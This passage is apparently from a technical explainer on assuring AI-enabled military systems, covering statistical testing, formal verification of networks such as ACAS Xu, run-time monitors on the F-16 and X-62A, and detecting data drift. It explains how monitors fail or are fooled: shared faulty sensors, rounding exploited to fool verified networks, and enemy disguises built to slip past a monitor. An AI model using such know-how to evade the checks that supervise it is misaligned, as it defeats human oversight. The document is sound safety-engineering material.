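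Keeping the test data secret prevents developers from fitting a model to it, but this protection weakens as testers report results. If testers report that the recogniser missed every tank under camouflage nets, the developers will add pictures of nets and retrain. The model improves, but the testers' old pictures of nets become weaker evidence about it. Under the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which partly addresses this problem if the testers keep finding new material.

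The independent set must also contain out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples unlike those in the training data. This addresses the kind of failure Simpson described. Since the set may contain far more of these samples than the army will meet in service, testers should report the results for them separately or weight them by their expected frequency.

The manual suggests judging whether a test is adequate by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. It also mentions combinatorial testing, which would suit the stop-sign detector described earlier. That detector had to work in 1,728 combinations of six conditions, such as fog, glare and damage to the sign. About 20 well-chosen combinations cover every pair of conditions at every level, for example the thickest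 fog with the most damaged sign. Testing these is an efficient way to find failures that two conditions cause together, but testers need many images of each combination to measure how often those failures occur.

Another suggested technique, differential testing, looks for disagreements between similar implementations. Testers could run the recogniser on the developers' computer and on the drone's processor, and examine every image that gets two different labels. They don't need to know the correct label to see that something is wrong.

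The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no confidence level, so the team testing the convoy drone would still have to justify choosing 300 passes or 775. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover an agent that learned to fly a fighter by trial and reward, although such agents are among the systems that most need a test method.

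In July 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Department of Defense) still listed the manual, unamended, in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The manual may soon change. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the operational test office that issued the manual, says that the office and its partners will overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. The office will do this with far fewer people than it had before the 2025 cuts.

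Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Results from particular tests are hard to generalise because small changes in an input can alter the output, the models have too many parameters to interpret, and developers change them quickly. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development and using mathematical proof to complement physical tests.

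The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. It warns that opaque components make performance unknown in untested scenarios, and that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. Its remedies include safety cases, adversarial testing, simulation and approval for one task at a time. Approving one task at a time makes statistical testing more practical, because testers can collect 300 passes for "warn of tanks on open roads in summer" much sooner than for every task the drone might perform.

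Simulation can make the required number of test hours feasible, but the resulting bound on the crash rate applies only to the simulated world. If 1,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times normal speed, they complete three billion hours in under three and a half years. Suppose, though, that the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that the drone meets once in 100,000 hours and that always makes it crash. The true crash rate is then at least one in 100,000 hours, however many billions of simulated hours pass without a crash. DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and relies on simulation to fill the gap. It insists that testers continually check the simulations against physical tests, but those checks can cover only conditions that somebody has observed.

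### Proving a property of a two-neuron network

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property, given a precise description of both. For a neural network, the property is usually that every input within a given range produces an output within a specified range.

Suppose a small network in the drone's autopilot steers it back to its route. The input x is the distance to the left of the route, from 0 to 200 metres. The output is the angle at which the drone banks to the right. The prohibition is that the drone must never bank by more than 12 degrees. The network has two neurons, each of which replaces any negative result with zero:

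- A = max(0, x)
- B = max(0, x − 100)
- bank angle = 0.1 × A − 0.1 × B

The quickest method, interval propagation, starts with the limits on the input and calculates the limits at each step of the network in turn. If x lies between 0 and 200, then A lies between 0 and 200, and B lies between 0 and 100. Combining the largest A with the smallest B gives an upper limit on the bank angle of 0.1 × 200 − 0.1 × 0 = 20 degrees. This is more than 12, so the method has not proved the property.

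It hasn't found a breach either. A can only be 200 when x is 200, and B is then 100, not 0. The method let A and B vary separately, so it allowed for a combination that cannot occur. Such bounds are always safe to rely on but often too wide to be useful.

Engineers can get an exact answer by splitting the problem at the point where B switches on. If x is at most 100, B is zero and the bank angle is 0.1 × x, which is at most 10 degrees. If x is more than 100, the bank angle is 0.1 × x − 0.1 × (x − 100), which is always 10 degrees. So the drone never banks by more than 10 degrees at any distance from 0 to 200 metres, and the property holds. A tester who tried every whole metre would have found the same maximum, but would have had to assume that the drone doesn't bank more sharply at distances in between, such as 137.4 metres.

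Splitting can double the number of cases with each neuron, because each neuron can be on or off. Two neurons give at most four cases, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Practical verifiers combine the two methods, using quick bounds to dismiss as many cases as possible and splitting only where the bounds are too wide. They produce a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or no answer within the time allowed.

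### ACAS Xu

The best-known demonstration concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's certified hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. They then needed assurance that the networks would not give dangerous advice in situations that fell between the table's entries.

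Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It scores five options, which are no turn and a weak or strong turn to either side. It has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The network is tiny compared with an image recogniser, but far too large to check every case by hand.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network must advise a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. They defined such an intruder as one 250 to 400 feet away, between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with each aircraft's speed in a given range. Reluplex took a little over five hours to prove the property for the one network they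 checked. It proved most of the others, found counterexamples to two, and ran out of time in a few cases.

ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. Its inputs are five physical quantities, so an engineer can write "close and approaching from the left" as a range of numbers for each. Unlike the zero-failure bound, the proof covers every one of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges, and it does not assume that they resemble a sample.

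But each property covers only a single piece of advice. A right turn that is correct now may lead to a left turn five seconds later, and the two aircraft may still collide. To rule that out, engineers have to verify the networks together with a model of how both aircraft move over time, which is much harder. The proof also does not cover errors in the inputs. If a faulty sensor places an intruder on the left when it is really on the right, the network will advise a strong turn towards it and still satisfy the property.

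### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each tool has a limited time to prove that a given network has a given property, or to find a counterexample. A tool loses far more points for a wrong answer than it earns for a right one, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false statements is worse than none. A tool called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025.

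Tools have improved rapidly on the original problem. The best ones have settled all 186 questions in the competition's ACAS Xu set, within a limit of about two minutes each. The organisers have also included far larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Network size is therefore no longer the clear barrier it was in 2017, but the properties checked on large networks are much narrower. For an image classifier, the property is usually local robustness, meaning that no small change to one particular image alters its label. In some of the VGG-16 tests, only a few pixels could change. Difficulty depends on the size of the input range as well as on the network, and verifiers still time out on many questions that are easy to state. Even if a tool has handled a larger recogniser, it may fail to verify a team's smaller one.

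### What a proof leaves out

For the vehicle recogniser, the main obstacle to a proof is stating formally what is to be proved. The army would like a proof that the recogniser never labels a bus as a tank. To state this formally, someone would have to define which sets of 30,000 numbers are pictures of a bus, and nobody can do that.

Local robustness is a substitute that engineers can state. Each number in the image runs from 0 to 255, and the property might be that changing any or all of them by up to 2 never turns the label "bus" into "tank". This helps against camera noise and some deliberate tampering. But a passing cloud can darken every pixel by 50, and a slightly different viewing angle changes the image far more. A verifier also checks the property only around particular images. If it succeeds for 950 out of 1,000 pictures of buses, the 95% describes that sample, and applying it to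 other images requires the same assumptions about independence and representative conditions as a flight test.

The description of the model may also differ from the model that flies. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, whereas a processor rounds. Suppose the drone's autopilot stored its factors to the nearest eighth. The factor 0.1 would become 0.125, and beyond 100 metres the drone would bank by 12.5 degrees and breach the 12-degree limit, although the proof was correct. Real processors round much more finely, but a very small error can matter if the proof leaves almost no margin. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to exploit rounding to construct inputs that fool a network that a verifier has declared robust. The remedy is to verify the arithmetic the drone uses, or to prove a stricter limit than the requirement and show that rounding errors cannot exceed the difference.

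Proofs also have assumptions that only measurement can support. Engineers may prove that the drone stays out of the hospital's keep-out zone as long as its position error is below 100 metres. If the satellite receiver exceeds that error once in 10,000 hours, the drone may enter the zone at up to that rate without contradicting the proof. To show that the assumption fails less often than once in 10,000 hours, the team needs about 30,000 hours of receiver data without such an error. The proof still helps, because receiver data cost less to collect than test flights past a hospital, and the army may already have them from other aircraft with the same receiver.

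Finally, a proof holds only for one set of parameters. If retraining changed the factor on B from 0.1 to 0.07, the drone would bank by 0.1 × 200 − 0.07 × 100 = 13 degrees at 200 metres, and the property would be false. Engineers would have to run the verifier again after every update. For networks the size of ACAS Xu's, that takes minutes, whereas another 30,000 flight hours would take the fleet of 200 drones nearly four months.

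## Limiting a learned component while it operates

Where a proof is impossible, or impractical to repeat after every update, engineers can leave the learned component unproved and limit what it can do in flight. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a separate and simpler run-time monitor checks the system many times a second and overrides the learned component when a limit is near.

### An unverified controller under a verified monitor

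Suppose the drone's developers train a new autopilot that steers to keep the road in view, and nobody can prove that it will stay out of the hospital's keep-out zone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls such an autopilot the primary controller. A much simpler fallback controller can do only one thing, such as stop and hover. The monitor compares the drone's position and speed with the limits and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. If it switches completely from one controller to the other, the arrangement is called a simplex architecture.

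Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which they can write as ordinary software with traceable requirements. Verifying them is no harder for a learned autopilot with 3 million neurons than for one with 300, and engineers do not have to repeat the work when developers retrain the autopilot.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), a monitor deserves this trust only if engineers isolate it and the property it checks is enough to ensure safety. A monitor on the same processor as the autopilot may freeze when the autopilot does, and a monitor that checks only height cannot keep the drone away from the hospital. As an example of a fallback, the paper cites the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller for efficient flight alongside a simpler one based on the older 747.

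### The last moment to intervene

A monitor that waits until the drone enters the zone intervenes too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but which no driver could stop in time. The monitor must therefore intervene at the last moment when the fallback can still keep the system safe. Intervening earlier would also be safe, but it would interrupt the mission unnecessarily.

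Suppose a version of the drone that can hover flies straight towards the zone at 40 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The drone needs

40 × 0.5 + 40² / (2 × 4) = 20 + 200 = 220 metres,

so the monitor must act 220 metres before the boundary. At half the speed the distance is only 60 metres. A fixed line at 220 metres would stop slow drones needlessly, so the monitor has to recalculate the distance as the speed changes.

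The distance at which the monitor must act depends on the drone's braking and on how accurately its position is measured. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 287 metres to stop, and a monitor that still acts 220 metres from the boundary will let it cross at 20 metres per second. If the measured position can be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor must act at 320 metres even with full braking. Engineers have to use the worst braking and the largest position error they expect, and each allowance reduces the airspace available for the mission.

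The original drone cannot hover, so its fallback has to end in another state that it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle for aircraft of this kind. At 40 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 280 metres. In still air, with the same half-second delay, the drone must begin its turn about 300 metres before a straight boundary. Wind would carry the circle towards the hospital unless the fallback corrected for it.

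Few aircraft are simple enough for a one-line formula to determine when to switch to the fallback. Many monitors instead repeatedly simulate where the aircraft would go if the fallback took over now, and switch just before the predicted path touches a limit.

Engineers must also decide when to return control to the learned autopilot. If they return it as soon as the drone has a metre to spare, the autopilot may head for the zone again and the drone will lurch back and forth. A latched monitor prevents this by keeping the fallback in control until the drone meets a separate condition, such as pointing away from the zone.

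Even the fallback may be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. The system accepts a new plan only if a checker finds that the plan stays within the limits and leads to a safe state. Otherwise it carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks did not collide under this scheme, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft.

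### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The best evidence that run-time assurance works comes from a system that supervises human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

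In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The collision avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. This ranking settled design choices. Because the system must do no harm, it stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Because it must not interfere, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. In each of these situations, the designers accepted that the pilot might crash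 without its protection.

One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. An unwanted recovery could therefore lead to more deaths than a missed one, because every later flight would be unprotected.

The designers also measured what pilots would regard as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. The recovery therefore has to start between the earliest time pilots would accept and the latest time set by the switching rule.

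Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives an older count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent rescue in July 2020. Neither count includes crashes that the system failed to prevent or recoveries that it made needlessly. But ground collisions had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and a specialist at the laboratory considers the problem "essentially solved" on the F-16 versions that first received the system.

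Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent than collisions with terrain, because a fighter carries a terrain map but must receive other fighters' positions in time. The laboratory developed a system to prevent both and flew it successfully in 2017, but the Air Force lacked a suitable encrypted data link for fighters to exchange positions.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades, mostly to evaluate flight control systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with it between December 2022 and September 2023, in a programme to develop learned controllers for air combat. In September 2023 the aircraft fought practice dogfights against an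 F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

The aircraft's monitor dates from the 1990s, long before the learned controllers, and checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board, according to The Air Current. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The teams also added rules for the exercise itself, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the developers.

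These protections let the team change the software quickly. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update a learned controller from flight data and fly the new version within hours.

An account from Edwards Air Force Base presents the dogfights as proof that aviation can use non-deterministic AI safely. That is true of AI used with these trips and safety pilots, on which the case for safety rested. The pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but even 21 flights without an accident would only show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate was below about 13% per flight. The software also kept changing, so that figure would not apply to any one version. An uncrewed fighter would have the trips but nobody on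 board to take over after a trip.

The work has since moved towards real missions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes an upgrade of the X-62A's sensors and computers that was under way in 2025. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a learned controller had flown the aircraft through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*.

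In April 2026 a learned controller used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel series tested another company's controller and stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. A radar comes next, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

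*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler monitor, also tried on the X-62A, that mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching between them. The fallback's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. If the fallback's share is a quarter, and the pilot commands a 60-degree bank while the fallback commands level wings, the aircraft banks by 45 degrees.

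The flight tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within these limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This was a demanding test of the monitor, but it was supervising a human pilot. The evidence for learned controllers is weaker. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related monitor to supervise a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

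### Why the learned component still needs evidence

Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, here the learned autopilot, and cannot replace that confidence. They give this warning even though they define an assured monitor as one that guarantees safety with any primary controller. In theory, such a monitor and its fallback would keep the drone safe whatever the autopilot did, so the autopilot would not need to be certified.

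Simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose that a real monitor, including its sensors and wiring, fails once in every 1,000 times the drone needs it. If the autopilot heads for the keep-out zone once in 1,000 hours, the drone enters the zone about once in a million hours. If a worse autopilot heads for the zone every hour, the drone enters it about once in 1,000 hours, which is ten times the earlier limit of once in 10,000. The monitor is adequate only for the first autopilot, so the team has to measure how often the autopilot needs correcting, and measure it again after retraining. Auto GCAS benefits from supervising trained pilots, who seldom need it to stop them hitting the ground.

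Similarly, Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends conventional safety monitors to make an AI component less critical, but still expects teams to demonstrate the component's performance with confidence that matches the remaining risk.

A monitor can also fail at the same time as the component it supervises if both use the same sensor. Suppose a faulty satellite receiver places the drone 300 metres further from the hospital than it really is. The autopilot flies on and the monitor permits it, because both have the wrong position. When the monitor calculates that 220 metres remain, the drone is already 80 metres inside the zone.

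Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and its terrain map. In December 2023, an F-16C crashed near Kunsan, South Korea, after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A monitor that took its data from the same unit would have lost that data at the same moment. Giving the monitor a separate sensor helps, provided that the same weather or jamming does not disable both.

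Target misidentification is harder to guard against, because a monitor can only enforce limits on things it can measure. Conventional software can compare a position with a boundary, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle in an image is a bus. A second recogniser might, but it would also be a learned component and may make errors on the same images as the first. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that perception errors pass into the description of the world that later checks depend on. They treat run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification.

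For the armed drone, a monitor can block any weapon release outside the authorised area or based on an image more than a second old. It would still permit an attack on a bus inside the area that the recogniser had mislabelled. The 200 limits on the X-62A protect the aircraft and its crew, but they would not reveal that a learned controller had intercepted an airliner instead of a T-38. The recogniser therefore needs its own evidence, however good the monitor is.

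False alarms also count against a monitor. Suppose a learned autopilot would crash a scout drone once in 10,000 flights. A monitor prevents that crash but also sends the drone home needlessly on one flight in 100, or 100 times in all. If each flight scouts ahead of a convoy, and one convoy in 50 has a tank ahead, about two of the convoys left without a drone will meet a tank without warning. The monitor therefore saves one drone but puts the army at greater risk. Engineers could reduce false alarms by widening the monitor's limits, but it would then miss more real dangers.

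### Fail safe or fail operational

So far the fallback has had a harmless state to reach, so the drone could fail safe, as a lift does when it stops at a floor and opens its doors. An airliner in flight has to keep flying, so the 777's simpler controller lets the aircraft fail operational.

In combat the harmless state may not exist. A pull-up rescues a student over Arizona, but a fighter that is flying low to hide behind hills may climb into view of enemy radar. The same manoeuvre can remove one danger and create another, so a fallback that engineers verified in peacetime has a narrower operating domain than it appears to have. The convoy drone has similar trouble:

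| Failure | Failing safe | Failing operational |
|---|---|---|
| The learned autopilot heads for the keep-out zone | The drone circles, and the convoy loses its cover for some minutes | A conventional autopilot follows the mapped road at a fixed height |
| The recogniser gets unfamiliar images | The screen goes blank, and the convoy may assume the road is clear | The operator gets unlabelled pictures and a notice to check them |
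| The radio link fails during an attack | The drone aborts, and the tank may fire on the convoy | The drone completes the attack, and nobody can stop it if the target is a bus |

For the autopilot, failing operational is clearly better, though engineers must build and verify a second way of following the road. Unlabelled pictures are worth having only if the operator has time to study them. (The monitors that detect unfamiliar images are part of the subject of drift.)

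Neither column offers a good response to the radio failure. For an attack on a single vehicle, aborting is easier to justify if the convoy has another defence, because the commander can arrange that defence beforehand, whereas nobody can call back a weapon. If the convoy has no other defence, the choice is between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives, and no monitor can make that choice acceptable. A commander has to make it before the flight, as with the conflicting prohibitions in the Patriot case.

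A fail-operational design also demands more assurance. A fallback that only flies the aircraft in circles needs a few pages of requirements, but one that could take over a dogfight would need most of the abilities of the learned controller it replaced and would be nearly as hard to certify.

### The operator as monitor

An operator who can override the learned component is also a monitor, so the switching rule applies to them too. Suppose the operator of the hovering drone sees its position with a delay of one second, then takes three seconds to notice a problem, decide and press "stop". The total delay is four seconds instead of half a second. The drone covers 160 metres in that time and another 200 while braking, so the problem must begin at least 360 metres from the boundary for the operator to stop the drone in time.

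When the drone is 360 metres from the boundary, the operator may see nothing wrong. If the learned autopilot normally turns away at 250 metres, an operator who presses "stop" at 360 will interrupt every good flight. An operator who waits to see whether the drone turns will be too late, because braking will begin only 90 metres from the boundary and the drone will enter the zone at 30 metres per second. To stop the drone in time from 250 metres, the operator would have to react within a quarter of a second of seeing the problem. Blaming the operator for such a failure would be unfair, because the designers left no time for anyone to prevent it.

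Air combat leaves a supervisor even less time to intervene. If the aircraft in the X-62A's dogfights closed at 1,200 miles an hour, they were little more than a second apart at 2,000 feet. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was arguing for fast machines when he said in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose." If he was right, a safety case for such a machine can't count its supervisor as a safeguard during the fight.

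The X-62A's safety pilots were in a much better position than most operators. They sat in the aircraft with their own controls, and their task was to protect the aircraft, not to win. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural network flying in formation, sets out similar conditions. The team would plan and simulate every scenario in advance and leave enough space between the aircraft for a safety pilot to recover. A pilot who knows what should happen next can recognise a deviation early. In combat the pilot has no such plan, and an unexpected turn may be either a fault or a good tactic.

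The same person also needs both the information and the power to act. The instructor over Arizona saw the dive and understood it, but could only shout to an unconscious student. The Patriot crew in 2003 had the power to hold fire and about a minute to decide, but lacked the information to identify the Tornado.

Operators also lose time when they supervise several machines. If an operator looks at six drones in turn for five seconds each, every drone goes unobserved for 25 seconds at a time, in which it flies a kilometre at 40 m/s. Assigning more drones to each operator saves staff but removes the supervision that may have justified a lower assurance level for each drone.

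People are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to call off a search because refugees have started using the road. For fast failures, the automatic monitor should act first and then give the operator time to take over. Gray described a safety trip, even from inside the cockpit, as a moment when things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. An operator on the ground, who may have been watching another drone, has to work out where this one is and why it stopped obeying the autopilot. If that takes 30 seconds, the fallback must keep the drone safe without help for at least that long. The team should measure the time with operators who do not know a failure is coming.

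## Drift: how a fixed model becomes unreliable

The monitors described so far check things such as position and speed. It is harder to notice that a frozen recogniser has become less reliable, because the change is in the images it receives or in what those images mean.

### Shift and drift

Let x be an image and y the true class of the vehicle in it, and let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting that combination. A shift is any difference between this probability in use and in the data behind the approval. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

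P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each kind of image occurs | P(y given x), what an image means | More of the vehicles stand under trees |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each class is | P(x given y), how each class looks | The enemy withdraws most of its tanks |
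| Concept shift | P(y given x), what an image means | P(x), how often each kind of image occurs | The enemy starts to move troops in ordinary commercial lorries |

Real changes are usually mixtures. Winter brings snow, but it also brings different traffic.

Drift is a shift that alters the model's performance. Many writers use "drift" and "shift" interchangeably, but a shift can be harmless. For example, if the convoys move from woodland to open country, the images change a great deal and the recogniser makes fewer errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shifts from label shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful if it raises the model's expected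 loss too far above its level in the original conditions.

### When targets become rare

Label shift can make a detector nearly useless without changing either figure its supplier quotes. Suppose a detector finds 90% of targets and gives a false alarm on 1% of other objects. If one object in ten is a target, 1,000 objects include 100 targets and 900 others. The detector gives 90 correct alerts and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alerts are correct.

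If only one object in a thousand is a target, the drone must pass 100,000 objects to encounter 100 targets. The detector still gives 90 correct alerts, but it also gives false alerts for 1% of the other 99,900 objects, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alerts that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 98.1% |
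| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 99.0% |

Overall accuracy rises slightly even as a larger share of alerts are false, because the detector is right more often about non-targets than about targets, and non-targets now make up more of what it sees. A team that monitored only accuracy would report an improvement while crews learned to ignore alerts that were wrong eleven times out of twelve. To keep 91% of alerts correct when one object in a thousand is a target, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

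The opposite change, in which targets become more common, is dangerous for a convoy. When one object in a thousand is a target, about one in 10,000 of the objects that trigger no alert is a target. When one object in ten is a target, that figure rises roughly a hundredfold, to about one in 90, although the screen looks the same.

### Changes that need a different remedy

Retraining is one response to drift, but several other problems produce similar symptoms and cost less to fix. For example, a clouded lens alters the images as fog would, but the roads and vehicles haven't changed, and cleaning or replacing the lens solves the problem. Ground crew can check for this by photographing the same printed test card before every flight and comparing the picture with last month's. If the card looks different, the camera is at fault.

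Deliberate deception differs from drift caused by snow because an enemy chooses the images and can adapt them to avoid detection. An enemy who knows how the monitor works can look for a disguise that makes the recogniser misidentify an object without triggering the monitor.

Operators can also change how they use the system. Suppose the army approved the drone to warn convoys, and a commander starts using its labels to choose artillery targets. The images and the error rate have not changed, but a mistake that used to stop a convoy for ten minutes can now kill the passengers on a bus. No test of the images will reveal this, so somebody has to record how people use the labels.

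### Comparing two batches of images

The simplest way to look for a shift is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent images with a reference batch from the approval. Whole images are hard to compare, so engineers usually reduce each one to a number, such as the recogniser's confidence in its chosen label.

Suppose the recogniser's confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of the 1,000 images in the reference batch and on 35% of the latest 200 images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares these percentages at every confidence level and takes the largest gap, which is 15 percentage points here if no other level gives a larger one. If nothing had changed, a gap of more than about 13 points would occur in only 1% of such comparisons, so the team concludes that the images have probably changed.

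The 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A team that runs the test every day for a year has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. The team could require a larger gap before raising an alarm, but it would then miss smaller changes and have to decide in advance how many tests it will ever run.

### A running score with a limit on false alarms

Sequential tests avoid this problem by accumulating evidence from one image to the next. Statisticians explain the method as a form of gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each new image, bets on how strange it will look compared with the reference images. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain, so a large gain is evidence that something has changed.

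The running score is the amount of money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and makes bets that are fair if nothing has changed. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the probability were 2%, a gambler who always stopped at £100 would have at least £2 on average, but fair bets keep the average at £1.

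A conformal test martingale is a score of this kind based on ranks. For each new image, the monitor calculates p, the share of reference images that look at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One of the bets in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the score by 1.5 − p. An image stranger than 90% of the reference images has a p of 0.1 and multiplies the score by 1.4, while an ordinary image with a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If every image after a change had a p of 0.1, the score would rise from 1 to over 100 in 14 images.

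The monitor reacts more slowly after a long quiet period, so a drone that has worked well for months would be the slowest to raise an alarm. A gain of 40% followed by a loss of 40% leaves the gambler with 84% of the money, so a score based on always making this bet usually shrinks while the images are ordinary. After 100 ordinary images the score is typically around 0.01, and it then takes about 27 strange images to bring it to 100. After 1,000 ordinary images it takes about 150.

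Practical monitors adjust their bets as they go, which reduces the loss but does not remove it. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. The one who starts just after the change has lost nothing beforehand, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. They prove that no monitor with a permanent limit on false alarms can achieve slower growth. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the standard versions can have delays proportional to the whole monitoring period, and constructs alternatives with logarithmic delays.

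A monitor that scores the model's confidence may miss a change that leaves confidence high. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) proposes monitors that update their estimate of what has changed as new data arrive. On three real data sets, including one from software that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

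### Measured delays and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on sequences of photographs that switched suddenly from clean to heavily corrupted. When the switch came after 8,000 clean images, the new monitor took a median of 51 images to detect it, compared with 245 for an earlier conformal monitor. The new monitor detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the older ones detected none in that time. The limit on false alarms was 5%, which corresponds to a score of 20. Only one monitor, an older one, exceeded the limit, reaching 10% in some tests. The corruptions were the most severe in a standard collection, so a gradual change such as the onset of autumn would probably take longer to detect.

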